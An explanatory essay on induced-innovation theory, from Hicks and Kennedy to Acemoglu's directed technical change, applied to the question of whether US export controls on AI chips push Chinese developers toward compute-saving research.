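# Induced innovation and restrictions on AI inputs: does scarcity of chips speed up research that saves them?

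## Chip controls and the claim that scarcity breeds invention

Induced innovation is invention whose direction or pace responds to the scarcity or price of an input. The British economist John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932. He argued that inventors have more reason to look for labour-saving machines when labour becomes more expensive relative to machinery. Economists have since applied the idea to land and to energy, for instance to the search for more fuel-efficient cars and heating after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022, and critics of the policy argue that the shortage will lead Chinese developers to invent ways of doing without them. The same reasoning would also apply if a government capped its own developers' computing power for safety reasons.

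Evidence that scarcity redirects research is not enough to show that a chip restriction defeats its own purpose. That much stronger claim also requires evidence that the redirected research outweighs the loss of the chips.

### Inputs and substitutes

AI developers depend on four main inputs: compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips of a given quality. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they can do many multiplications at once, and AI work is largely multiplying tables of numbers. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the GPU market. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of its chips at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years.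 A fixed limit on chip performance therefore becomes more restrictive over time. At that rate, a buyer held to one generation of chip for four years ends up with chips about a seventh as fast as the newest.

Algorithms are the design of a model, the procedure for training it, and the way software spreads the arithmetic over the chips. Skilled people need compute to find better ones because they have to test their ideas. Developers therefore split their compute between experiments (research compute), final training runs and serving users. A shortage of chips can slow down the research that would save chips, whereas a shortage of farm hands does not stop an engineer from designing a harvester.

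Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a method yields from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with 1,000 chips and standard methods, whose efficiency is set at 1, has an effective compute of 1,000. A second laboratory with only 250 of the same chips, but methods four times as efficient, also has an effective compute of 1,000. By this measure, the two can train equally capable models.

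A laboratory that has lost three quarters of its chips might get part of the way to that efficiency of 4 by switching to methods it already knows, which economists call substitution. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues note that numbers stored in 16 bits take up half the memory of numbers stored in 32 and are quicker to calculate with, though with some loss of precision. A laboratory still using the longer format could switch immediately. To get the rest of the way, it would have to invent something. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart, since a developer that releases a frugal model after losing its chips may have made a discovery, or may have adopted techniques that better-supplied rivals knew but did not need. Substitution can take a laboratory only as far as the best method already known, while an invention adds a new method that remains available after the restriction ends and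 that competitors can find too.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the standard measure of how readily a firm can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which the firm uses two inputs, divided by the percentage change in their relative price, with output held constant. If compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to researchers' pay and a laboratory responds by employing 20% more researchers per chip, σ is 2. If it employs only 5% more, σ is 0.5. Inputs count as substitutes when σ is above 1 and as complements when it is below 1. The threshold is 1 because above it the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on the input that became more expensive, and below it a larger share. An export ban acts like a steep price rise, since each chip that a firm can still get is worth more to it. If σ is low, chips become a bottleneck and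 additional researchers mostly wait for machines.

### US controls since 2022

The first controls date from 7 October 2022 and cover both what China can buy and what it can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, set them out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Licence requirements took effect at once for chipmaking tools and on 21 October for advanced chips. The tool rules apply to Chinese plants that make advanced memory chips or logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer. They matter for induced innovation because they obstruct one obvious response to a chip ban, which is to make the chips at home.

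The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both calculated and communicated with other chips above set speeds, so a powerful chip with a slowed connection could pass. On 17 October 2023 the government dropped the communication test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density. The same package restricted more kinds of chipmaking tools and extended the chip controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Its chip rule took effect on 16 November 2023. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) followed on 5 December 2024 with a further round of controls.

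On 15 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

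The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on individual chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on sales to China. In 2025 the US government began requiring licences for it, which halted sales, and later agreed to grant them. Since 15 January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. Sellers must show, among other things, that their shipments to China are no more than half of their shipments to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese firms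 could legally buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the rule change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

The Chinese government then held back chips that the US had approved for export. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries only in August, with Beijing deciding on imports case by case. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The American licensing policy still stands; on 2 December, the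 research firm Rhodium Group treated its withdrawal as one scenario for the future. This makes the effect of US controls harder to measure, because Beijing caused part of China's chip shortage in late 2026, and any research prompted by that part is not an effect of American policy.

The latest rule covers remote access to chips. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in, say, Malaysia, and Tang and Tran called such cloud access a "path of least resistance" for restricted firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips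 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and repeals the diffusion rule. A law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of the government's processing-performance measure. That equals about 570 chips at the 21,000-unit ceiling that the January rule set for sales to China, far fewer than the number in the clusters that train leading models. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

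This interim final rule has been law since its publication on 19 November 2026, and the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It is too recent to have had any measurable effect on research, but its existence suggests that the earlier controls were incomplete. As long as Chinese developers could rent American chips abroad, the controls made compute less convenient and probably more expensive for them but did not cut it off, so the pressure to invent was weaker than one would expect from the text of the rules.

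### Three tests of self-defeat

The backfire claim is that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to invent methods that need fewer of them and Chinese industry to make its own, eventually leaving China stronger than it would have been under open trade. Many people believe a shortage led the laboratory DeepSeek to invent chip-saving methods. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, is the best-known advocate of a version of the backfire claim. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises his camp's position as the view that tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

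The opposing claim is that compute is too hard to replace for research to make up for the loss, and that American developers can adopt any new method themselves and run it on more chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports the controls in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), where he welcomes the rule on rented compute as protecting America's lead.

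People on the two sides often talk past each other because "backfire" can mean several things. Call the country that imposes a restriction the sender and the country it is aimed at the target. There are then three tests of whether the restriction defeats itself:

1. The research test: does the target do more research into saving the restricted input than it would have done without the restriction?
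2. The capability test: does the target end up more capable than it would have been without the restriction?
3. The gap test: does the target's gap to the sender end up smaller than it would have been without the restriction?

All three compare what happens under the restriction with what would have happened without it. Chinese models have improved a great deal since 2022, but they would have improved anyway, so the improvement alone doesn't show what effect the restriction had.

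An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. It uses effective compute as the measure of capability. Without a restriction, the target would have 100 units of compute and the sender 200, and ordinary progress would bring both to an algorithmic efficiency of 2. The restriction cuts the target's compute to 40 units, and the target assigns more of its researchers to saving compute.

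| Case | Target's effective compute | Sender's effective compute | Sender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 × 2 = 200 | 200 × 2 = 400 | 2.0-fold |
| Restriction; target reaches efficiency 3 | 40 × 3 = 120 | 200 × 2 = 400 | 3.3-fold |
| Restriction; target reaches 5.5 and keeps its methods secret | 40 × 5.5 = 220 | 200 × 2 = 400 | 1.8-fold |
| Restriction; target reaches 5.5 and the sender copies it | 40 × 5.5 = 220 | 200 × 5.5 = 1,100 | 5.0-fold |

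With an efficiency of 3, the restriction meets the research test and fails the other two. As Hicks would expect, scarcity has made the target's methods 50% better than they would have been, but the target is still weaker and further behind. An observer who looked only at the target's publications would see a burst of innovation and might well conclude that the controls had backfired.

If a restriction leaves the target a fraction *f* of the compute it would have had, the target meets the capability test only if its efficiency exceeds 1/*f* times what it would otherwise have reached. Here *f* is 0.4 and the target would otherwise have reached an efficiency of 2, so it needs more than 5. An efficiency of 5.5 is enough. The target also meets the gap test if its methods stay secret, because the sender's lead then shrinks. If the methods spread to the sender, the lead grows to fivefold, even though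 the target is better off than it would have been under free trade.

Which of these outcomes should count as failure depends on what the sender wanted. The stated concern in the 2022 announcement was chips that help China build advanced weapons, which the capability test fits best. The stated aim of the January 2026 rule is to maintain American technological superiority, which depends on the gap between the two countries. Tang and Tran complain that Washington has never decided whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. Chinese self-reliance, which worries Huang's camp, is a separate outcome, since China might have fewer and worse chips if it made them all itself than if it imported them. A safety cap that binds every developer equally has no sender to measure a gap against, so only the research and capability tests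 apply.

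## What decides which input research tries to save

A shortage of chips leads to more research into saving chips only if inventors expect that research to be more profitable than the alternatives. A laboratory that has lost most of its chips might still gain more from software that saves its researchers' time than from research that saves chips. Hicks thought that prices determine which input inventors try to save. Later economists found that the choice also depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

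### Hicks's claim and Salter's objection

In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks described a change in relative input prices as "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", one that saves on the input that has become relatively more expensive. He called such inventions "induced" and distinguished them from "autonomous" ones, which would have appeared even if prices had not changed. The book also introduced the elasticity of substitution as a tool of analysis (Flatau 2020, *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*).

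Hicks did not make clear how an induced invention differs from substitution. *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion* (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986), a long survey of this literature, describes the trouble this caused. In later work, Hicks called induced inventions the "children" of an autonomous one. The first invention sets off an expansion, which makes labour scarce and raises wages, and labour-saving follow-ups keep the expansion going. He admitted that he had left it "rather obscure" whether the follow-ups were new knowledge or mere substitution.

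The Australian economist Wilfred Salter raised a more basic objection in 1960. A firm in a competitive market hires each input until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. When wages rise, the firm cuts back on labour until this is true again, so labour ends up no more expensive than machinery relative to what it yields. Salter wrote that "the entrepreneur is interested in reducing costs in total, not particular costs". An AI laboratory that can save $1 million on chips or $1 million on salaries has no reason to prefer saving on chips merely because they have become scarce.

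Thirtle and Ruttan consider the dispute largely verbal. Salter counted every design that engineers could produce with existing scientific knowledge as a known technique, so he classed most of what other people call invention as substitution. But his point that firms care only about total cost doesn't depend on that definition. The best reply to it is that research projects usually offer a percentage improvement in the use of some input, rather than a choice between equal savings, and a percentage is worth more on a larger bill. If a laboratory spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on researchers, a method that needs 10% less compute saves $8 million, while a tool that lets it manage with 10% fewer researchers saves $2 million. Because the laboratory cares only about total cost, it works on saving compute.

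This reply also answers the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought that Hicks's argument rested on a fallacy. Elster pointed out that employers as a group might want labour-saving inventions in order to hold wages down, but no single employer can affect the general level of wages. An employer does not need to affect that level to gain from the invention, because its own wage bill shrinks whatever happens to wages elsewhere.

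Hans Binswanger, an agricultural economist, worked out a more careful version in the 1970s. In his model, firms do more research into saving an input when they expect to spend more on it in total over the years they will use the invention. They do less when the research becomes more expensive or less productive. Expected spending matters here because chip controls may not last. A Chinese laboratory that expects to buy H200s next year has less to gain from a chip-saving method than one that expects the shortage to continue.

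In 1966, Syed Ahmad described a firm choosing among all the techniques it could develop with a given research effort. A change in input prices changes which technique is cheapest to use, and so which one the firm develops. Ahmad also warned that the available inventions may tend to save one input more than others, whatever the prices are. If ideas for saving compute are easier to find than ideas for saving researchers' time, laboratories will produce them with or without a chip shortage.

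Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan extended Ahmad's approach to farming and tested it on data from Japan and the United States for 1880 to 1960. Farmers used more fertiliser per hectare when fertiliser was cheap relative to land, which fits the idea that plant breeders had responded with varieties that make good use of fertiliser. This is weaker support for induced innovation than Ruttan and Thirtle judged it to be in a later survey, because farmers who spread more of a cheaper fertiliser on the same crops would produce a similar correlation.

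### Kennedy's innovation possibility frontier

Charles Kennedy built a theory on the percentage argument in 1964. He assumed that each year a firm can choose among possible improvements, and that saving one input faster means saving the other more slowly. He called the best available combinations the innovation possibility frontier. The firm picks the combination that cuts unit costs fastest. That cut is the sum of the percentage savings on each input, each weighted by the input's share of total cost.

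An invented menu with three options shows how the choice depends on cost shares.

| Option | Saving on compute | Saving on labour | Cut in unit cost if compute is 50% of costs | Cut in unit cost if compute is 80% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 2% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| B | 6% | 6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| C | 2% | 8% | 5.0% | 3.2% |

A firm that spends half its budget on compute chooses B. If that share rises to 80%, the firm switches to A and its research shifts toward saving compute.

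Hicks's account needs correcting because, in the frontier model, research responds to an input's share of costs, which scarcity can raise or lower. When σ is below 1, scarcity raises the share, and under Kennedy's rule more research goes toward saving the scarce input. When σ is above 1, the share falls and research shifts away from saving that input.

Kennedy wanted to explain why labour's and capital's shares of national income had stayed roughly constant. If inventions save capital faster than labour and σ is below 1, capital's share of costs falls. Saving capital then becomes less attractive, and research shifts back toward saving labour until the shares settle.

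Critics asked where the frontier came from and why firms would behave as Kennedy supposed. The economists Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus both found it hard to justify assuming that a firm seeks the fastest immediate fall in costs rather than the largest profit over time. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains why having the firm maximise long-run profit instead doesn't fix the model. A firm that doubles all its inputs doubles its output, and if it also doubles the productivity of those inputs, its output quadruples. At fixed prices such a firm can always profit from growing, so the calculation generally has no solution. A firm in a perfectly competitive market also spends all its revenue on its inputs, leaving nothing for research.

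Nordhaus concluded that competition could survive in Kennedy's model only if "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period". In that case nobody decides to do research, which Elster called "maximisation without a maximiser", and the theory explains progress only by assuming a menu of possible improvements that it does not explain. Nordhaus also doubted that the menu would stay the same after firms had used it. After the compute needed for a task has been halved several times, the next halving will probably be harder, but on Kennedy's frontier it is no harder than the first.

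### Acemoglu's inventors

Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2001, final version 2002) added the missing decision-makers by separating the firms that use technology from the firms that invent it. The users are competitive and take prices as given. The inventors hold a monopoly over what they invent, and the profit from it pays for their research. This removes the difficulty with increasing returns, because no single firm chooses both how many inputs to hire and how productive to make them.

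Z is compute and L is research labour. Firms make a final product, here AI capability, from a compute-intensive component and a labour-intensive one. Producers of the compute-intensive component, which includes running experiments and training models, combine compute with tools that work only with compute, such as software that spreads arithmetic efficiently over many chips. Producers of the labour-intensive component, which includes designing and interpreting experiments, combine researchers with tools that help only researchers. Each unit of an input becomes more productive when there are more kinds of tool for it. T is the ratio of compute-augmenting to labour-augmenting technology, so it rises when compute-saving methods improve faster than labour-saving ones.

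An inventor decides which kind of tool to develop by comparing profits. If P is the price of the compute-intensive component relative to the labour-intensive one, the profit from a new compute tool relative to that from a new labour tool is:

relative profit = P^(1/β) × (Z/L)

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of each component's revenue that goes to compute or to labour rather than to the tools. The power 1/β is greater than 1 because a higher price for the component both raises the value of each tool and leads producers to buy more tools.

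Acemoglu called the two parts of this formula the price effect and the market size effect, and a shortage of chips makes them work in opposite directions. The price effect encourages invention for the scarce input. When compute is scarce, so is the compute-intensive component, which then sells for more, so a tool that helps to make it earns more. The market size effect favors the abundant input, because a tool for chips sells better when there are more chips to use it on.

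To find out which is stronger, one needs to know how much the relative price rises. In the model P^(1/β) is proportional to (T × Z/L)^(−1/σ). Prices respond to effective quantities, so better compute tools lower the price of the compute-intensive component just as additional chips would. The response is large when σ is small, because buyers cannot easily make do with the other component. Substituting this into the first formula gives:

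relative profit = constant × T^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Scarcer compute makes compute tools more profitable if σ is below 1, because the exponent on Z/L is then negative, and less profitable if σ is above 1, because the exponent is then positive. When σ equals 1, the two effects cancel.

Inventors can enter either line of research. They move into the more profitable one until an additional tool there earns no more, relative to its cost, than one in the other line. If the relative cost of inventing the two kinds of tool stays the same, relative profit must return to its original level, which gives the long-run result:

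T = constant × (Z/L)^(σ−1)

The same ratio determines how firms divide their spending between compute and labour, so T rises in the long run exactly when compute's share of spending rises relative to labour's. Kennedy was therefore right that cost shares steer research, though his model had no inventors who would respond to them.

### Cutting compute to a quarter

Suppose a restriction cuts an economy's compute to a quarter of its previous level and leaves its number of researchers unchanged. If all the ratios were 1 before the cut, Z/L is now 0.25.

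The first case is σ = 0.5. When the number of chips in use falls to a quarter, the market size effect cuts the relative profit of a compute tool to a quarter. But the compute-intensive component is hard to replace, so the price effect multiplies that profit by 4², or 16. Compute tools therefore become four times as profitable as labour tools. Inventors turn to compute tools, and the improved tools relieve the shortage and lower the relative price of the compute-intensive component. Once T, the relative quality of compute tools, has doubled, their relative profit has fallen by a factor of 2², or 4, to its original level. With a quarter of the compute and T doubled, relative effective compute, T × Z/L, is half what it was.

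With σ = 2 the market size effect is the same, but the price effect only doubles profits because buyers switch easily to the other component. Compute tools therefore become half as profitable as before. Inventors move to labour tools, and profits balance again only when T has fallen to a quarter. This means that labour-augmenting methods end up four times as far ahead of compute-augmenting ones as they would otherwise have been, not that anyone forgets how to use chips well. Relative effective compute falls to a quarter of a quarter, or a sixteenth.

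The general formula for relative effective compute is (Z/L)^σ. Since σ is positive, a cut in compute always reduces it. Induced innovation reduces the relative loss without reversing it when σ is below 1, and increases the loss when σ is above 1. Only at σ = 0, where nothing can substitute for compute, would T rise fourfold and fully offset the cut. For the restrictions to backfire, T would have to rise more than fourfold.

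A smaller ratio does not necessarily mean greater harm. When σ = 2, relative effective compute falls to a sixteenth largely because the economy has found ways to manage without compute. If the economy spent equal amounts on compute and labour before the cut, compute's share of spending falls to 20%. When σ = 0.5, that share rises to 67%, which shows how much the remaining shortage hurts. The estimates of σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) range from no measurable substitutability to 2.6, depending on the specification, so it is unsettled which case is closer to AI research.

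How much research offsets the scarcity depends on whether past progress makes further progress harder or easier. In *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, Acemoglu (2007) allowed the cost of improving a technology to rise as the technology advances. The exponent σ−1 then becomes (σ−1)/(1+σδ), where δ measures how steeply the cost rises. If the cost grows with the square of the level already reached, δ is 1. With σ = 0.5, T then rises by a factor of only 1.6 and relative effective compute falls to 0.4. In another version of the 2002 model, past progress on compute tools makes further progress on them easier, so research offsets more of the scarcity. At a middling strength of this effect, T rises about 2.5-fold and relative effective compute falls only to 0.63. At every strength the model allows, relative effective compute stays below its original level.

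### Augmenting an input and favouring it

An invention augments compute if it lets each chip do the work of more chips. It is biased toward compute if it raises the value of one more chip relative to the value of one more researcher. When σ is below 1, an invention that augments compute lowers that relative value, so it is biased toward researchers.

Suppose every researcher in a laboratory needs the results of large experiments and has few other tasks worth doing while waiting for them. An invention that halves the number of chips needed for each experiment augments compute. But it also makes chips less scarce, so another chip is now worth less relative to another researcher, who could use the freed chips. The invention is therefore biased against compute. If chips and researchers were good substitutes, the same invention would lead the laboratory to want more chips relative to researchers.

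The last two columns of the table show the difference in prices after the cut to a quarter. They give the value of an additional chip relative to that of an additional researcher, compared with the same ratio before the cut.

| σ | T, relative compute-augmenting technology | Relative effective compute | Relative value of a chip before technology adjusts | Relative value of a chip after technology adjusts |
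|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/2 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1.6 | 1/4 |

Inventors improve compute-saving methods at σ = 0.5 and neglect them at σ = 2, but in both cases the change in technology halves the relative value of a chip. Acemoglu proved in 2007 that when there are two inputs and every invention augments one or the other, technology becomes biased against the input that has become scarcer, unless σ is exactly 1, in which case scarcity does not change the bias.

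Acemoglu later noted that Hicks's word "economising" could mean either idea. If it means augmenting the scarce input, Hicks was right only when σ is below 1. If it means reducing the relative demand for that input, the theorem supports him at any value of σ except 1, where technology does not change. Andreas Irmen has defended Hicks with a different model, in which inventors improve individual tasks and labour scarcity makes each worker more productive.

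In the last row of the table, chips become scarce and yet end up worth less than before. This happens when σ is above 2, or above 2+δ if research costs rise. Inventors turn away from compute tools so sharply that the remaining chips lose more value from the lack of good tools than they gain from being rare. Acemoglu was mainly interested in the reverse case, where a growing supply of educated workers can lead to so many inventions suited to them that their relative wages rise. For chips, this would mean that a country with plenty of compute attracts inventions that make compute still more valuable, while a country without it develops other kinds of technology.

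The theorem does not cover every invention. Some inventions raise the productivity of both inputs, and in one of Acemoglu's counterexamples a single technology helps labour more than it helps Z. A cut in Z leads inventors to develop less of this technology, which hurts labour more than Z, so technology shifts in relative terms toward the input that became scarce. A better general-purpose training method could have this effect if it made both chips and researchers more productive.

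Acemoglu's more general result concerns the value of an input without comparing it with another. When an input becomes scarcer, the induced change in technology lowers the value of one more unit of it, or at least does not raise it. This holds for many kinds of technology, but the proof applies only to small changes in supply. Acemoglu gives an example in which the result fails for a fivefold difference in supply, so it may not apply to a country that loses three quarters of its chips unless further conditions hold.

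### Where AI departs from the assumptions

*The Neoclassical Approach to Induced Technical Change* (Brugger and Gehrke, 2016) surveys the models from Hicks to Acemoglu and finds them still unsatisfactory in several respects. Three of the assumptions behind the worked example are especially doubtful for chip controls.

One assumption is that the restricted country is a closed economy, whose inventors serve only its own market. Suppose instead they could sell to the whole world. In the invented example used earlier to compare the three tests, the target had 100 units of compute and the sender 200, so cutting the target's compute to a quarter reduces the world total from 300 to 225. If σ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, inventors selling to the world market would raise T by about 15%, compared with doubling it in a closed economy. With the world market, the target's relative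 effective compute would fall to 0.29.

Patent protection can change which market inventors serve. Acemoglu describes a model he built with Fabrizio Zilibotti in which rich countries do all the research and poor countries copy it without paying. Inventors earn nothing from poor countries, so they design only for the skilled workers who are abundant in rich ones. The resulting technology suits poor countries badly. Likewise, if American laboratories design their methods for abundant compute and Chinese laboratories copy them, China might keep getting methods that work best with more chips than it has.

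Free entry into research is also doubtful. AI developers mostly invent for their own use and do not sell their methods as tools, but Acemoglu showed in 2007 that the choice of technology solves essentially the same problem whether competitive firms develop their own, a public laboratory gives it away or a monopolist sells it. The greater difficulty is that few teams can do this research, and they need time to change direction. The formula for T describes an economy after inventors have fully adjusted to a lasting change in supply, but US rules on some chips have changed within a year.

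The assumption that fits AI worst is that a shortage of compute does not make compute-saving research more expensive relative to other research. In Acemoglu's models, inventors pay for research with the final product, and he notes that his main results hold as long as all types of technology take the same mix of inputs to invent. But compute-saving methods have to be tested on chips, while developing a tool for organising laboratory notes takes hardly any.

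The effect can be large. If σ is 0.5 and the cut makes compute-saving research twice as expensive relative to labour-saving research, inventors will stop when compute tools are still twice as profitable as labour tools. T then rises by a factor of only 1.4, and relative effective compute falls to 0.35. If the relative cost of compute-saving research rises fourfold, it fully offsets the fourfold rise in the relative profit of compute tools caused by the cut, so research does not change direction and T does not rise.

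All these results concern ratios. T can double because progress on compute-saving methods speeds up or because progress on everything else slows down, and the capability test depends on which. The 2007 paper gives a benchmark for the level of output. Suppose a public laboratory chooses technology to maximise the economy's total output, net of research costs. It could have developed the compute-saving methods while chips were plentiful, and with more chips those methods would have produced more than they do now. It chose other methods because they were better still. In such an economy, losing chips always lowers net output, however the laboratory responds. A shortage can leave a country better off only if something was wrong with its research beforehand. For example, inventors might have been doing too little because they captured only part of the benefit, and Acemoglu examined in 2010 when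 scarcity would push them to do more.

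## When scarcity raises the overall pace of invention

A shortage can change what inventors work on without making them invent more. If a laboratory moves ten researchers from improving its models' answers to using fewer chips, its research changes direction but may not speed up. Whether scarcity can also raise the pace of invention, and so produce advances that increase total output, is an older and more disputed question.

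### Habakkuk's American factories

In 1962 the economic historian John Habakkuk argued that scarce labor had sped up invention in the 19th-century United States. Land was cheap and fertile, so people could earn a good living by farming, and manufacturers had to pay high wages to attract workers. Habakkuk thought this gave American manufacturers more reason than British ones to replace workers with machines, and that American technology advanced faster as a result. Robert Allen has made a similar argument about 18th-century Britain. The spinning jenny and the water frame spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where the machines saved less money.

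Critics of Habakkuk have replied that American interest rates were high too, so the capital for machines was also scarce. In theory, scarce labour can also discourage invention, because it leaves fewer workers to use a new machine and lowers the profits of firms that might buy it. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) points out that the most commonly used models of economic growth therefore predict the opposite of what Habakkuk claimed.

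### Acemoglu's theorem

Acemoglu showed that scarcity of labour can speed up or slow down technical advance, depending on how better technology affects the value of one more worker. He calls technology strongly labour-saving if an improvement lowers that value, and strongly labour-complementary if an improvement raises it. Scarcity speeds up advance when technology is strongly labour-saving and slows it down when technology is strongly labour-complementary. The theorem also applies to any other input.

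In a hypothetical factory, for example, the tenth worker adds 8 units of output a day with the old equipment. With a new machine, the tenth worker would add only 5, because the machine does much of the work. If that worker leaves, the factory loses 8 units a day without the machine and 5 with it, so the machine becomes worth 3 units a day more. If the machine instead raised the tenth worker's contribution to 12 units, it would become worth 4 units a day less when the worker left.

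This test is stricter than the one for the direction of research, which depends only on relative values. An invention that makes an input go further lowers the input's value relative to other inputs whenever σ is below 1. To lower the input's value in absolute terms, the invention must also overcome the general rise in output that it brings. In an economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, Acemoglu's condition amounts to requiring that the input's share of costs be less than 1 − σ. For example, if σ is 0.5, compute must account for less than half of costs, and if compute accounts for 80% of costs, σ must be below 0.2. When σ is 1 or more, such an invention is never strongly input-saving.

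Machines that take over whole tasks from workers are more likely to qualify, because they can produce without the workers they replace. They can qualify even though technology has raised wages over the past two centuries. In Acemoglu's model, each new machine lowers wages when firms adopt it but adds to a stock of knowledge that raises them later.

### A minimum wage that increases output

Acemoglu illustrates the theorem with an economy that uses labour, capital and land. The level of technology, θ, is the extent to which machines have taken over tasks from workers. With capital and land both fixed at 1 and a labour supply of L, production is governed by

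G = 3[θ + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)]

and developing the technology costs 3θ²/2. A monopolist develops it and sells machines that embody it. The monopolist's profit is G minus the development cost, which is highest when θ = 1 − L^(1/3).

At first the labour supply is 1/64. Its cube root is 1/4, so θ is 3/4 and the wage is 4. The government then imposes a minimum wage of 5. Employment falls by almost half, to 1/125. The cube root of 1/125 is 1/5, so technology advances, with θ rising to 4/5.

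Whether the economy produces more after paying for the technology depends on how much of the benefit goes to the inventor. Net output is mG minus the development cost, where m is the economy-wide benefit per unit of benefit to the inventor. If m is 1, the inventor captures the whole benefit. The table shows the loss of workers separately from the gain in technology.

| | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
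| Net output before the minimum wage | 1.594 | 4.031 |
| Effect of losing workers, with technology unchanged | −0.038 | −0.075 |
| Effect of better technology, after its cost | +0.004 | +0.124 |
| Net output after the minimum wage | 1.560 | 4.080 |

Net output rises if m is above about 1.41 and falls if it is below. Acemoglu's formula for m never gives a value below 2, so net output rises in his example whatever the machines' share of production is. This contradicts his statement that net output can fall when that share is large enough.

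The example proves that scarcity can raise output, but it is a favourable case. Labour's contribution, measured by the wage bill, is less than 3% of G, so the economy loses little when the number of workers halves. Compute is a far larger share of an AI developer's spending. Acemoglu's general conditions also imply that output is more likely to rise if the lost input was adding little, if technology responds strongly to its loss, and if inventors had been capturing only a small part of the benefit.

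### Why a backfire needs a market failure

In the column for m = 1, better technology adds only 0.004, a tenth of what the loss of workers takes away. This is an instance of what economists call the envelope theorem. A firm that has chosen its technology to maximise net output is like a walker at the top of a hill, for whom a small step in any direction makes almost no difference to height. In symbols, where Y is net output,

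dY/dL = ∂Y/∂L + (∂Y/∂θ)(dθ/dL)

The second term is the effect of the induced change in technology. At the best choice of technology, ∂Y/∂θ is zero, so that term disappears and only the direct effect of losing labour remains.

A large change cannot fully offset the loss either, because the firm, like the public laboratory in the 2007 benchmark, could have made the same change before the shortage. Acemoglu makes the same point about Habakkuk's factories. In a fully competitive economy without spillovers, American machines would have lowered net output in Britain, because British firms would already have installed them if they raised it.

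Scarcity can therefore increase output only if firms were developing too little of the technology beforehand. Knowledge spillovers are one possible cause. A laboratory that publishes a chip-saving method pays for the research while its competitors share the savings, so it may do less of this research than would be best for all of them together. Monopoly pricing has a similar effect, because the inventor ignores the part of the benefit that goes to customers. Firms may also fail to coordinate if each would gain from investing only when the others do too. A shortage that pushes all of them toward more research could then help.

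Spillovers are plausible in AI, where several Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download. But the spillovers can also reach American laboratories and so widen the sender's lead. The target's government could also correct the underinvestment by subsidising research, which requires no restriction on chips. A restriction therefore leaves the country better off only compared with a case in which its government had failed to correct the underinvestment.

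### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have had much the same argument about environmental rules. In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, claimed that strict regulation often makes firms more competitive. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that well-designed standards can trigger innovations that offset the cost of compliance, and in some cases save more than that cost.

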